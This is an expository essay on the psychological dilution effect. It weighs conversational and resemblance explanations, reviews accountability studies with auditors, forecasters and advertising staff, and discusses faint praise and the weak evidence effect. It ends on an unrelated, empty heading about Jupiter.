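Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, defended the research and set out what he saw as limits of Kemmelmeier's alternative. He calls that alternative motivational, whereas Kemmelmeier calls it social-perceptual. The labels reflect an ambiguity in the need for structure, which is both a wish for a clear picture and a perceptual habit of sorting people into categories. If dilution depends on the wish, it should change when people's motives change, for example when they have a reason to think harder, but a new motive might make little difference if dilution depends on the habit.

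In *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened When Nondiagnostic Objections Are Added?*, Kemmelmeier (2007) replied that Igou's objections had no merit. The title jokingly presents those objections as irrelevant information that should not weaken good evidence. But Kemmelmeier accepted that Igou had identified one unanswered question, the role of processing motivation, or how much effort people want to put into thinking about the information.

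The two sides were closer on another point than their tone suggests. Kemmelmeier denies that conversational norms are the basis of dilution, but he allows that they can play a role in eliminating it. These claims are consistent, just as glasses can correct poor eyesight that a lack of glasses did not cause. A person might dilute because irrelevant details weaken a resemblance, then stop by deliberately setting those details aside once a researcher has said they are random.

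Igou sees a related limit in his own side's evidence. He thinks explicit messages about random selection presumably trigger intensive reasoning, so we can't learn much from them about whether people reasoned consciously in the experiments without such a message. He still believes the messages work by changing how people interpret the conversation. But if the messages make people think in a way they otherwise would not, their success cannot by itself establish what people were doing before they received them.

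This makes the test less even-handed than it first seemed. If a clear, believable notice does not reduce dilution, that is strong evidence against the conversational account. If the notice removes dilution, the conversational account gains some support, but the rival account can still explain the result with the added assumption that people can correct for a bad habit once someone points it out.

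### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would need to measure what participants believed as well as what they answered. *Conversational expectations as a basis for order effects in persuasion* (2007) did this for the related question of why the order of arguments affects how persuasive they are. Order mattered when participants could rely on the usual expectations about conversation, but had no reliable effect when the researchers discredited them. The study also measured how important each argument seemed to participants, which accounted for the effect of order on their attitudes.

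The same approach would suit dilution. Researchers could ask participants how important each irrelevant fact seemed and why they thought it was there. If the conversational account is right, a notice about random selection should first make the facts seem less important, and the people whose ratings fall most should be the ones who stop diluting. If dilution vanishes but the ratings don't change, the notice must have worked in some other way. Researchers would have to ask these questions after the prediction, because asking them earlier would itself make people think about relevance.

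A second notice would help address the worry that participants merely do what a warning suggests. Researchers could tell one group that the facts were chosen at random, tell another that an expert chose them for their relevance, and tell a third nothing. The conversational account predicts the least dilution in the random group and the most in the expert group. People told nothing should resemble the expert group because, on this account, listeners assume relevance without being told to.

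The choice of facts could further distinguish the accounts. On the resemblance view, a typical detail such as the engineering student's old radios should make a prediction based on his degree more extreme, even if the radios were picked at random from a long list. On the conversational view, the radios should lose their influence, as should any other randomly selected detail. The experiment would then test for two opposite changes, and a general tendency to become bolder or more cautious after a notice could not produce both.

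It would also need many more people than the earlier studies. The quantity of interest is the dilution among people told nothing minus the dilution among people told that the facts are random. With four equal groups of n people and a standard deviation of 1.3, its standard error is 1.3 × √(4/n). For a 90% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 3.24 times the standard error. This gives:

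people in each group = 4 × (3.24 × 1.3 ÷ true difference)²

| Points of extremity lost when people are told nothing | Points lost when the facts are random | Total number of people needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (as for David in 1989) | 0 | about 350 |
| 0.45 | 0 | about 1,400 |
| 0.45 | 0.225 | about 5,600 |

The middle row is a reasonable target because effects from small published experiments tend to shrink in replications. The last row shows how many participants it would take to confirm that conversational norms explain half of the effect, which may well be true. Including accountability would double the number of groups, and testing whether the notice works differently for accountable and unaccountable people would take still more participants.

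Judgments of moral character would be a sensible place to start, because researchers can be fairly confident that there is an effect to remove. The four studies in *The Moral Dilution Effect* averaged more than 600 participants, so experiments near this scale are practical. However, they addressed a different question, whether irrelevant facts make good people seem less good and bad people less bad. McHugh and Igou, who wrote the paper, based their prediction on representativeness, or judging by resemblance to a type. Igou is also the main defender of the conversational account, which suggests he does not regard the two explanations as mutually exclusive.

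It is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment. When *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reviewed earlier work on dilution, the most recent research it cited on the role of conversational context was the 2007 studies. This suggests that the dispute stopped without being resolved, but the evidence is weak because a review in a paper on another subject can miss studies.

*Fooling Yourself* adds evidence from a setting where people revise their beliefs step by step. Participants first formed a belief from diagnostic evidence, then received clues, presented as a story, that favoured neither of two possibilities. They often went back to a probability of exactly 0.5, as if they had learned nothing so far. For someone who had reached 80% on good evidence, that reset would require equally good evidence for the other possibility, with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 4, but the clues had a ratio of 1 to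 1.

The clues had more influence as part of a narrative than in an abstract setting, and more than messages saying there was no new information. The comparison with these messages favours the conversational account, because they remove the presumption of relevance about as completely as possible. But they also remove the details of the story, which could have spoiled a resemblance or failed to confirm an expectation. A fairer comparison would use the same narrative clue with a note saying it was chosen at random.

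By contrast, *Fooling Yourself* reports that LaBella and Koehler (2004) could not reproduce dilution when people revised their beliefs step by step, and that their participants largely ignored neutral evidence. This is hard to explain on the conversational account, because giving someone new evidence and asking for a fresh judgment strongly suggests that the evidence matters. It is no easier to explain if people automatically average in whatever they see. A test of the presumption of relevance would therefore benefit from presenting the facts both all at once and one at a time, since a notice can only remove dilution where some dilution exists.

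## When accountability helps, harms or does nothing

When researchers first compared accountable auditors with anonymous ones, they found no difference in how much irrelevant facts diluted the two groups' judgments. Accountability would matter a great deal in auditing if it made irrelevant facts more influential, because auditors routinely have to justify their judgments. Senior colleagues review their files, and regulators or courts may read them years later. The students in Tetlock and Boettger's 1989 experiment, by contrast, would not normally have to tell anyone why they expected a stranger to get good grades.

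### Accountable auditors and anonymous ones

Perry (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*, describes the main experiments. Hackenbrack (1992) gave auditors a case about a company, with facts that made fraud more or less likely and work papers that had no bearing on it. The auditors estimated how much the company's risk of fraud had changed. In a separate task, they rated important facts of the same kind presented alone, which gave Hackenbrack a measure of how much such facts should have changed their estimates. Their estimates changed less when they also had the work papers.

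When the important facts pointed to more fraud, work papers that put the company in a good or bad light diluted the estimates more than neutral ones did. Eilifsen and colleagues report that the tone of the work papers made no difference when the facts pointed to less fraud. Hackenbrack discussed accountability at the end of his paper but did not vary it.

Hoffman and Patton (1997) asked auditors to estimate the risk of fraud in six cases, some of which included irrelevant facts. The researchers promised some auditors anonymity and told others that they might have to defend their answers to a panel of experienced auditors. Irrelevant facts lowered the estimates in both groups, and did not lower them more in the accountable group. The accountable auditors gave higher estimates of fraud risk overall.

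Perry concludes that accountability worked against dilution, but a higher risk estimate isn't necessarily less diluted. Suppose anonymous auditors rate the risk at 70 out of 100 from the relevant facts alone and at 60 after also reading the irrelevant ones, while accountable auditors rate it at 78 and 68. The accountable auditors are more suspicious in both cases, but the irrelevant facts lower both groups' estimates by 10 points.

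Glover (1997) expected accountability to increase dilution and time pressure to reduce it. Auditors first judged eight short cases, each about the risk that a company had misstated the money its customers owed it. They then judged one long case, which combined the relevant facts from one of the short cases with irrelevant material. Dilution was measured as the difference between their judgments of the long case and the matching short case. Auditors under time pressure diluted less. Accountability had no significant effect, with or without time pressure.

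In Shelton's experiment, *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence* (1999), experienced auditors judged whether a company was likely to stay in business, and irrelevant facts did not seem to sway them. These auditors were managers and partners. Partners answer for the whole audit, so years of being accountable evidently don't necessarily leave people susceptible to irrelevant facts. However, Shelton did not vary accountability, and the auditors' greater experience is probably the better explanation.

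### Why auditors might react differently from students

Announcing accountability matters only if it changes how accountable people feel. The 1989 experiment created a strong contrast, because students expected either an interview or complete confidentiality. Auditors, however, spend years writing notes for a reviewer, and they may bring that habit to an experiment even when promised anonymity. If so, both groups in the audit experiments felt accountable, including the "anonymous" one. Hoffman and Patton's announcement was also weaker, because their auditors heard only that they might face a panel, whereas the 1989 students expected an interview.

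The two audiences also differed. The students could not guess what the interviewer thought of Robert, whereas auditors know that a panel of experienced auditors most fears an undetected fraud. The higher fraud estimates of Hoffman and Patton's accountable auditors therefore fit the finding by Tetlock and colleagues that people who know an audience's views tend to agree with it. If those auditors simply became more suspicious, there is no reason to expect them to form elaborate theories about irrelevant facts, as the accountable students did.

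Chance could also explain the difference. The 1989 result was only modestly significant, so an identical experiment would miss the effect about four times in ten, even if the true effect were as large as the 1989 estimate. Two such experiments would both miss it about one time in six. This is only a rough guide because the audit experiments had different designs and sample sizes, but two null results are weaker evidence than they seem.

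In *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, Favere-Marchesi and Pincus studied internal auditors, who check the records of the organisation that employs them. They found that accountability affected both how often the auditors diluted their judgments and by how much. An effect in either direction would show that accountability can matter to professionals, but only an increase in dilution would repeat the 1989 result. They also varied the level to which the auditors reported, which made no significant difference, so there is no sign that the effect grows with the seniority of the audience.

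Internal auditors may have less experience with outside reviewers than the auditors in the earlier experiments, so an announcement might have made more difference to them. This is a guess, and testing it would require both kinds of auditor in the same experiment.

### Less time, longer checklists

Other changes to an auditor's task have had clearer effects on dilution than accountability has. Glover found that auditors who were short of time gave less weight to irrelevant facts, and suggested that they filtered the evidence and concentrated on what mattered. By contrast, the students in the 1989 study, who had a reason to think harder, gave irrelevant facts more weight.

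Hurrying does not always improve judgment, though. Perry describes a 1990 study by McDaniel in which auditors under time pressure checked a company's inventory less accurately and took less adequate samples. People in a hurry ignore some information, which helps only if that information is irrelevant.

Thoroughness can also increase dilution. Wood (2012) had some auditors work through a checklist of fraud risk factors before they estimated the risk of fraud, and these auditors diluted more than auditors without one. Wood argues that the checklist led them to give irrelevant facts more importance. Perry showed some auditors excerpts from the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors in the United States. These auditors tended to dilute slightly less, but the difference was not consistently significant.

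Eilifsen and colleagues had more success by changing the form of the information and the answer from probabilities to frequencies, such as the number of companies out of a hundred. In two experiments, auditors' judgments showed less dilution with frequencies, though some dilution remained. The improvement was clearest when the irrelevant evidence was favourable to the company. Eilifsen and colleagues suggest that frequencies make the arithmetic easier, which leaves people with more capacity to set irrelevant facts aside. On that explanation, frequencies help by reducing mental work, which accountability increases.

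### When people think harder, and whether it helps

Philip Tetlock said in an interview published by Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said that for accountability to help, people must not know the audience's views, must have no earlier position to defend, and must respect the audience. The first two conditions come from his experiments in the 1980s.

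Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of the research lists more conditions under which accountability helps. Besides advance notice, people need an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how they reached their judgment than in any particular result. Psychologists use the term "process accountability" when people answer for how they reached a judgment, and "outcome accountability" when they answer for whether it turned out right.

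The 1989 experiment met the two best-known conditions, advance notice and an audience with unknown views. The students thought in more complex ways, but their predictions got worse. The conditions therefore help predict when people will think harder, but not whether thinking harder will improve their answers.

Whether it does depends on the task. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, propose a framework for predicting when accountability reduces a bias, when it has no effect and when it makes the bias worse. Their earlier review had already set out the main idea:

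- Accountability should help when people go wrong because they overlook useful information or don't examine their own reasoning.
- It should do nothing when people lack a formal rule that the task requires. Nobody works out Bayes's rule because an interviewer is waiting.
- It should do harm when people use information that they ought to leave out, provided that it isn't obvious they ought to leave it out.

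Dilution belongs in the last category. Without the word "obvious", the framework would predict that accountable people will be swayed by anything at all. But the word also creates a risk of circular reasoning, because researchers could decide after an experiment that the irrelevant facts must have been too subtle, or not subtle enough. They can avoid this by asking a separate group beforehand how relevant each fact looks.

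### More information, used more fully

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) provide the most direct evidence that the same change in behaviour can help or do no good. When participants judged other people's attitudes, process accountability led them to use more of the available information, which improved their judgments only when the information was relevant. Tetlock and Mellers also cite the study as evidence that accountability can improve calibration, meaning how well the probabilities people give match how often they turn out to be right.

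This suggests that accountability makes people use more information without making them better at choosing it. Whether that improves their predictions could depend on the information. Suppose people average whatever facts they use, and a description contains one fact that justifies a prediction 1 point above average and four that justify no change. Someone who uses the good fact and one useless fact predicts 0.5 points above average, while someone who uses all five predicts 0.2. If all five facts had been unbiased but imprecise clues to the same answer, using all five would have given the more accurate prediction.

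Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance*, studied a task in which using more information should help. They showed 247 undergraduates short videotaped scenes of four employees at work, in two sessions over two weeks. The students, acting as the employees' manager, then rated each employee's performance. The researchers controlled how well each employee actually performed by varying the proportion of good and bad scenes. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated the employees more accurately.

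Attention would help here because an attentive rater remembers more scenes. If an employee does well in 14 of 20 scenes, the correct figure is 70%. A rater who remembers 5 scenes, picked at random, will typically be off by about 18 percentage points, and one who remembers 15 will be off by about 6. The real experiment may not have worked exactly like this, but a rater who took in more of the scenes would generally have been more accurate.

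Accountability also led these raters to move towards what their audience seemed to want. In another condition, Mero and Motowidlo told raters that the employees' previous ratings had been too low. Accountable raters in this condition gave more favourable ratings than those who did not have to justify themselves. The same response to a known audience may explain the auditors' higher fraud estimates.

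### Choosing what looks relevant

Corneille and colleagues found that accountable people do leave information out, although the simple rule implies that they are poor at this. They apparently decide what to leave out by judging whether the information looks suitable for the question.

In one study, participants all read the same assigned essay against euthanasia and guessed what its writer really thought about the issue. The researchers told some participants that the essay came from a psychology seminar and asked them to look for defence mechanisms in it, such as denial and projection. They told others that it came from a linguistics seminar and asked them to look for figures of speech.

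People tend to think that opinions about euthanasia depend on personality, so the psychology exercise seemed to offer insight into the writer's opinion and the linguistics exercise did not. In fact neither did, because the writer had no choice of position in either seminar.

The table gives participants' average guess of the writer's opinion, from 1 (completely against euthanasia) to 9 (not at all against it). Low numbers mean participants took the essay as the writer's sincere opinion.

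| Where the essay supposedly came from | Anonymous participants | Accountable participants |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology seminar | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Linguistics seminar | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Accountability made people more careful about the linguistics essay but had no reliable effect on how they treated the psychology essay. Even with the linguistics essay, it reduced the bias without eliminating it, since 3.9 is still on the "against" side of the scale.

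The accountable participants seem to have relied on the essay to judge the writer's attitude when they thought it came from a psychology seminar, but not when they thought it came from a linguistics seminar. In the psychology group, the more strongly participants felt the essay opposed euthanasia, the more strongly they thought the writer did, with a correlation of .72. In the linguistics group, the correlation was −.19, not significantly different from zero.

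This experiment had only 40 participants, or 10 in each group if the researchers divided them evenly, so the exact sizes of these differences are not reliable. The pattern still fits the 1989 results better than the simple rule does. Facts about Robert's cheerfulness and love life seem relevant when judging a student, just as an essay full of defence mechanisms seems like a guide to someone's personality. If accountable people keep information that seems relevant and work harder to interpret it, they are likely to give both too much weight.

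In another experiment by the same researchers, participants read no essay. They learned only what kind of research the essay had supposedly come from, and they could choose the midpoint of the scale if they felt unable to judge. When the research seemed suited to the essay's topic, only 10% of anonymous participants chose the midpoint, compared with 50% to 60% of accountable participants, who expected to explain their answers. The suitable setting had created an impression of knowing something about the writer, but accountable participants noticed that they knew almost nothing.

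Accountability may therefore protect people from a vague feeling of being informed, but not from actual details that seem informative but aren't. This compares separate experiments with different instructions, and nobody has tested the distinction with the descriptions used in dilution research.

### Professionals who recognised weak research

Advertising staff did better at telling good information from bad. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) reports an experiment in which people from several advertising agencies first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. The experiment varied how diagnostic the research was and whether participants expected to be accountable for their predictions.

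Accountable participants paid close attention to the research. When it had little diagnostic value, they relied more on their own judgment. This is a counterexample to the idea that accountability never improves selection, because they appear to have made this shift after seeing that the research was weak.

Setting the research aside was easier than ignoring the detail about Robert's tennis, for three reasons. The participants were professionals judging the kind of material they worked with. They were judging the quality of a whole body of research, while the students had to sort individual facts within a short description. They also had existing opinions to use in place of the research. Relying on those opinions would improve their predictions only if the opinions were good, and it may also reflect a wish to stick with a view they had already expressed.

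Other results from the experiment suggest that accountable staff cared about more than accuracy. In the research and account departments, accountable people gave the research more weight than their unaccountable colleagues did, while in the creative departments they gave it less. Each group moved towards the approach its own supervisors were likely to favour. Accountability also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. But the accountable students in 1989 were slightly less confident than the others, so accountability does not consistently raise confidence.

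### Answering for the method or for the result

Lerner and Tetlock's conditions favour process accountability, but people who answer for their methods may concentrate on looking thorough. Tetlock and Mellers describe a worry that intelligence analysts would spend their effort on convincing superiors of their rigour rather than trying to understand the world. Outcome accountability can lead people to manipulate results. When managers at the food company H. J. Heinz could earn bonuses only if profits rose every year, they shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services so that the accounts would show a yearly rise.

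Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two in a forecasting tournament. Over ten months, 1,850 people estimated the probability of political events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile by a certain date. They could update their forecasts until each question closed. All first took a 90-minute forecasting course, which taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened.

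The researchers then randomly assigned the forecasters to be accountable for their accuracy, their process or both equally. People in the process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it depended on other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning, and half on four measures of activity: the number of forecasts they made per question, links they included in their explanations, news stories they opened and longer comments they wrote. Forecasters did not know exactly which activities counted. The researchers chose the four measures because they had correlated with accuracy in the tournament's first three years.

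The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities someone gives and what happens. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 2. The table gives scores for each group's average forecast. The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the right answer on every yes-or-no question to earn the same score.

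| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.277 | 63% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process only | 0.330 | 59% |

The group held accountable only for accuracy did best, but its lead was modest. When Chang and colleagues analyzed individual forecasters instead of group averages, the process group's disadvantage was even smaller, about 0.018 on the Brier scale, and the gap was not significant on a different measure of error. The two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and the difference appeared on later ones.

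A separate comparison found a much larger gap between forecasters held accountable for accuracy (0.282) and forecasters who were not accountable at all (0.411). Accountability may not explain the whole difference, because Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were not well matched. The unaccountable forecasters had no training and received no feedback. The lack of feedback could have contributed to the gap, but the lack of training probably didn't, since untrained people held accountable for accuracy did as well as trained ones (0.269 against 0.277).

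Feedback may also explain why the people held accountable for accuracy pulled ahead of the process group over time. They received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions was settled, about three times a month. The process group learned how events had turned out but did not receive a detailed account of its accuracy until the end of the season. Forecasters who regularly get accuracy scores can learn that some kinds of news never help and stop using them, while those scored on effort and good explanations have less reason to stop.

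The students in 1989 had no such opportunity, since they made only two predictions. A forecasting tournament is unusual in providing so many questions with definite answers, so its results do not establish that outcome accountability works better in general. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting at a baseball batter to get a hit, which tells him what to achieve but not how. The criticism is fair when people get only one attempt.

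The process group, whose members had to explain their thinking, wrote the most persuasive explanations. Other forecasters changed their predictions 10.6% of the time after reading one, compared with 8.2% for explanations from the group held accountable only for accuracy. When forecasters did change their predictions, however, their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation.

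The tournament measured forecasters' accuracy, not which facts they used, so it gives only indirect evidence about how they selected facts. A direct test would have people predict the grades of many real students from descriptions that mix study hours with details like playing tennis. Some people would expect questions about their reasoning, others would be accountable for their accuracy, and half of each group would learn the true grade after every prediction. If feedback is what improves selection, the people who receive it should gradually stop using the tennis detail under either kind of accountability.

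## Is it a mistake to be swayed by irrelevant details

Accountability does harm by increasing dilution only if people are wrong to dilute their judgments. Tetlock and Boettger assumed this for most of their 1989 paper, then questioned it at the end.

Researchers who call dilution an error argue from multiple regression, the standard statistical method for predicting one thing from several others. In a regression, adding a worthless predictor gives no reason to trust a good one less. Someone who thinks study hours predict grades should therefore rely on them just as much after reading about tennis. The bead experiments, where the right answer can be calculated, also support this view.

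In defence of people who are swayed by irrelevant details, Tetlock and Boettger argue that speakers normally stick to the point, so a "good Bayesian" would start out thinking that the details probably matter. They expected that experiments could eventually show why irrelevant details weaken people's judgments, but doubted that it would be as easy to settle whether they should.

*Errors and Mistakes* (Funder, 1987) defines an error as a judgment in an experiment that departs from some model of how to judge, and a mistake as a wrong belief about the real world. A habit that produces errors about Robert, who doesn't exist, might still produce true beliefs about real people described by real speakers. That depends on what a listener can properly infer from a speaker's choice to make an irrelevant remark.

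### Presuming relevance does not justify a milder judgment

Suppose a listener is 80% sure, or at odds of 4 to 1, that Robert's grades are above average. The speaker then mentions that Robert plays tennis. The listener is convinced that this matters but has no idea whether it is a good or bad sign.

If tennis is a good sign with a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds rise to 8 to 1 and the belief to 0.889. If it is a bad sign with a ratio of 1/2, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the belief to 0.667. The belief could fall further than it could rise, so lowering it a little might seem prudent.

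But the two possibilities are not equally likely. Say that a "good sign" means two-thirds of strong students play tennis and one-third of weak ones do, and that a "bad sign" means the reverse. The listener already thinks Robert is probably a strong student, so learning that he plays is a slight reason to think that strong students play. Someone who began with no opinion about tennis should now put the chances at 0.6 for a good sign and 0.4 for a bad one. The average of the two possible beliefs is then:

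0.6 × 0.889 + 0.4 × 0.667 = 0.8

The listener should stay at 80%. In general, people should not expect new evidence to move their own belief in a particular direction, because if they did, they should have moved it already. People seem to understand this rule when they think about others. In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) found that people did not expect new evidence to shift someone else's belief systematically in either direction when both had started with the same belief.

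A listener who carelessly gave the two possibilities equal chances would end up at 0.778, a small dilution. Some people may dilute this way, but it is a slip in reasoning and can't serve as a defence.

Listeners who presume that a detail is relevant could justifiably disagree more in their judgments. If 60% of them decided that tennis was a good sign and 40% that it was a bad one, their answers would spread out around the same average, but in the dilution experiments the average itself moved.

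### What the speaker could have said instead

The defence also needs the premise that a speaker with something stronger to say would have said it. Suppose the speaker knows Robert well and wants to recommend him. The probability that the speaker offers only a trivial detail is 0.3 if Robert's grades are above average and 0.6 if they are not, because there is then less good material to choose from. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 1/2, so the listener's odds that Robert's grades are above average fall from 4 to 2, and the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.667.

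Tennis still has no bearing on grades in this example. The listener's belief falls because the speaker mentioned tennis instead of something stronger. This is consistent with the rule that evidence can't be expected to raise or lower a belief on average. A stronger remark would have raised the belief to 0.875, and before the speaker says anything, the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.8.

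This is called being "damned by faint praise". Harris, Corner and Hahn argue in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013) that weak praise lowers listeners' opinion of someone because they draw a conclusion from the important evidence that is missing. According to their earlier conference paper, *Damned by Faint Praise* (2009), silence about a claim counts against it exactly when the speaker is more likely to stay silent if the claim is false than if it is true.

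How much a listener can infer from an omission depends on how complete the speaker's account should be. A traveller who can't find Oxford on the timetable for the train from Cardiff to London can safely conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. A reference letter is less complete than a timetable, but a teacher who supports an application to study mathematics by praising the applicant's punctuality has still obviously omitted the applicant's mathematical ability.

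### An applicant who tried to look smart

In the 2009 experiment, 95 Cardiff undergraduates read a fictional application from a pupil called James Driver, who wanted to study mathematics. They rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, and rated him again after reading a reference. The weak reference praised him only for being punctual and doing his best to look smart. The strong one described a sharp and clever pupil who could analyse other people's proofs.

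| Who wrote the reference | What came before the remark about punctuality | Effect of the remark on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| His mathematics teacher | Nothing | Fell |
| A tutor who met him once a term | Nothing | No reliable change |
| His mathematics teacher | The strong reference | Rose |

The same words counted against James when they came from someone who must have known how good he was at mathematics. Participants' explanations fit this reading. One wrote that the teacher had "left out lots of information about his ability".

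The evidence that expertise matters is moderate. The difference between the teacher and the tutor was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Harris and colleagues also asked participants how likely the referee would be to say nothing about James's ability if James had it and if he did not. Only 4 of the 62 people who had read the weak reference by itself gave answers that did not meet the condition for faint praise, and none of the 4 lowered their ratings. But most of those who read the tutor's letter must also have met the condition, and their ratings did not reliably fall.

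The result after the strong reference makes it hard to defend dilution as a response to faint praise. Participants in a dilution experiment also receive a strong fact, and when James's teacher had already praised his mathematics, the trivial remark raised his ratings slightly instead of lowering them. Harris and colleagues had predicted that it would not lower them, because faint praise counts against James when it leaves out the important thing, and the teacher had already mentioned that.

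This result is also hard to explain under the rival account, since people who averaged strong praise with weak praise should have judged less favourably. However, the remark was weakly favourable, not strictly irrelevant.

A defender of dilution can answer that Robert's description still has an obvious gap. Studying 31 hours a week suggests good grades, but the description omits whether he is any good at his subject. A speaker who knows how long Robert's relationships last probably knows that too. If people dilute because of this omission, irrelevant details should affect their judgments less when a strong fact, such as Robert's marks from last term, leaves little more to say.

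People who read only about the study hours did not learn Robert's marks either, but the silence would affect them less because a speaker who stops after one fact may not know any others. A speaker who also mentions tennis and dating evidently knows a good deal and had room to say more.

### The Stick Contest

Faint praise is one example of the weak evidence effect, in which weak evidence for a claim makes people believe it less. Philip Fernbach and his colleagues named the effect in 2011 and presented it as a failure of reasoning. *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* cites an example from their work in which people estimated the chance that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. They gave lower estimates after reading a sentence of weak supporting evidence, although others who read only that sentence rated it as favourable.

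Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, argue that this can be sound reasoning if the evidence comes from someone trying to persuade. To test the idea, they invented a game modelled on a trial. A judge must decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, is above or below 5 inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each may show the judge one. One contestant wins if the judge answers "longer", and the other wins if the judge answers "shorter".

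If the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick, that stick is above average, but a contestant who always shows the best evidence has no stick longer than that. If the lengths are whole inches and all equally likely, the chance that the average length is above 5 inches is then only about 3%. If the same stick had been drawn at random, the chance would be about 54%.

The 723 participants first said which sticks they would expect each contestant to show from an example set. They then played the judge. On a scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers meant more belief in what the contestant was arguing for, the weakest evidence had these effects:

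- The 67% of participants who expected contestants to show their strongest stick gave an average of 34.7.
- The 33% who did not expect this gave an average of 50.1.

Only the people who expected contestants to give their strongest evidence treated weak evidence as a bad sign. They were right if contestants do this, and under the simple assumptions above they should have treated weak evidence as a much worse sign than they did.

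Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations rather than assigning them, so the two groups may also have differed in attention or motivation. Everyone answered the question about contestants first, which could have prompted them to think about strategy when they became judges. The researchers also compared their model with one in which people hold evidence to a minimum standard and count anything below it as a negative, whoever supplies it. Their own model fitted better, but the margin was small relative to the uncertainty in the scores. The clearest support for their model is the difference between the two groups, which a theory that ignores the speaker does not predict.

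### How much dilution could this excuse?

Contestants and referees are arguing for something, but the researcher describing Robert is not. For faint praise to explain dilution in both directions, participants would have to think the researcher wanted to prove opposite things about the two Roberts.

A more plausible version of the defence is that a neutral speaker who knows Robert well might be expected to mention whatever is most striking about him. Such a speaker would have something striking to say about the work of a very good or very bad student, but not about that of an ordinary one. A list of trivial details would then suggest that Robert is ordinary, whether the first fact suggested a good student or a bad one.

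Suppose, for example, that someone who knows about the 31 hours gives Robert a 60% chance of high grades (3.7), a 30% chance of average grades (3.0) and a 10% chance of low grades (2.3). The predicted grade is 3.35. If speakers are twice as likely to fall back on trivia about an ordinary student as about a very good or very bad one, hearing trivia changes the chances to 46%, 46% and 8%, and the prediction falls to 3.27. If Robert is idle and the original chances are reversed, trivia raises the prediction from 2.65 to 2.73. Both predictions move towards the average grade of 3.0, and neither listener has made an error.

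The pretest in the 1989 experiment doesn't rule this out. Most raters denied that the details were signs of an average student, but they were judging the details themselves, not what could be inferred from an informed speaker having nothing better to offer.

The size of the effect is harder to defend. Trivial details make the prediction in this example about 23% less extreme, but they made predictions of Robert's grades 45% less extreme among people promised confidentiality and 82% less extreme among people who expected an interview. To justify the 45%, speakers would have to be nearly 4 times as likely to resort to trivia about an ordinary student as about an unusual one. To justify the 82%, they would have to be about 16 times as likely. Different starting chances would change these figures, but a ratio anywhere near 16 is hard to believe when the speaker is a researcher who has already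 warned that the information may not be useful.

Participants also learned nothing from the interview about how much the researcher knew or would have mentioned, so they had no new reason to read more into the choice of details. The thoughts that Tetlock and Boettger quote are all about Robert, not about what the researcher had left out, so they don't support the possible defence that the interview merely made people think the inference through. Some of the basic effect may therefore be reasonable, but the extra dilution under accountability looks like an error.

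### Where the defence fails

The argument from silence works only if a speaker knows about the matter and chooses what to say. Otherwise, a trivial detail is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, so it should not change belief in the claim. This applies to beads drawn from a box and to facts that a computer picks at random from a file.

The conversational defense also fails when listeners have learned that nobody chose the facts for their relevance. Experiments with warnings and random selection therefore help us judge whether people are making a mistake, as well as explain why they are swayed. Someone whose judgment is still diluted after a clear and believable notice that the facts are random has made an error even by the standards of conversation. Dilution is harder to excuse after a vague warning that some of the information may be irrelevant than after no warning,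 but listeners could still suspect that the speaker had little to say.

Some informed speakers don't offer their strongest evidence either. Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018), in *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, asked 566 people to imagine that they were journalists choosing up to three interviews for an article. They saw 5, 10 or 15 interviews, in which all but one person strongly agreed with a claim. Most participants included the dissenter, even when the other 14 people agreed. A reader who assumed that such a journalist had printed the strongest evidence available would greatly underestimate the support for the claim.

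Another 571 people read articles of this kind. They were more likely to call the journalist biased when everyone quoted agreed, so they did think about how the journalist had chosen the evidence. But this suspicion didn't reverse the effect of the quotations. Average confidence in the claim was 82.8% when the quotations were unanimous and 69.0% when they included the dissenter.

Job interviews are a case where dilution may be a mistake in Funder's sense. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) examines why people trust free-form interviews although a large body of research finds that they predict little. People may trust them because interviewers can make sense of almost anything a candidate says. Their predictions may be poor because irrelevant impressions dilute useful information about the candidate. Dilution is hard to defend here on the grounds that irrelevant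 details show the candidate has nothing better to say, because the interviewer steers the conversation. A candidate may talk about tennis only because the interviewer asked about hobbies.

### Methane storms on Jupiter

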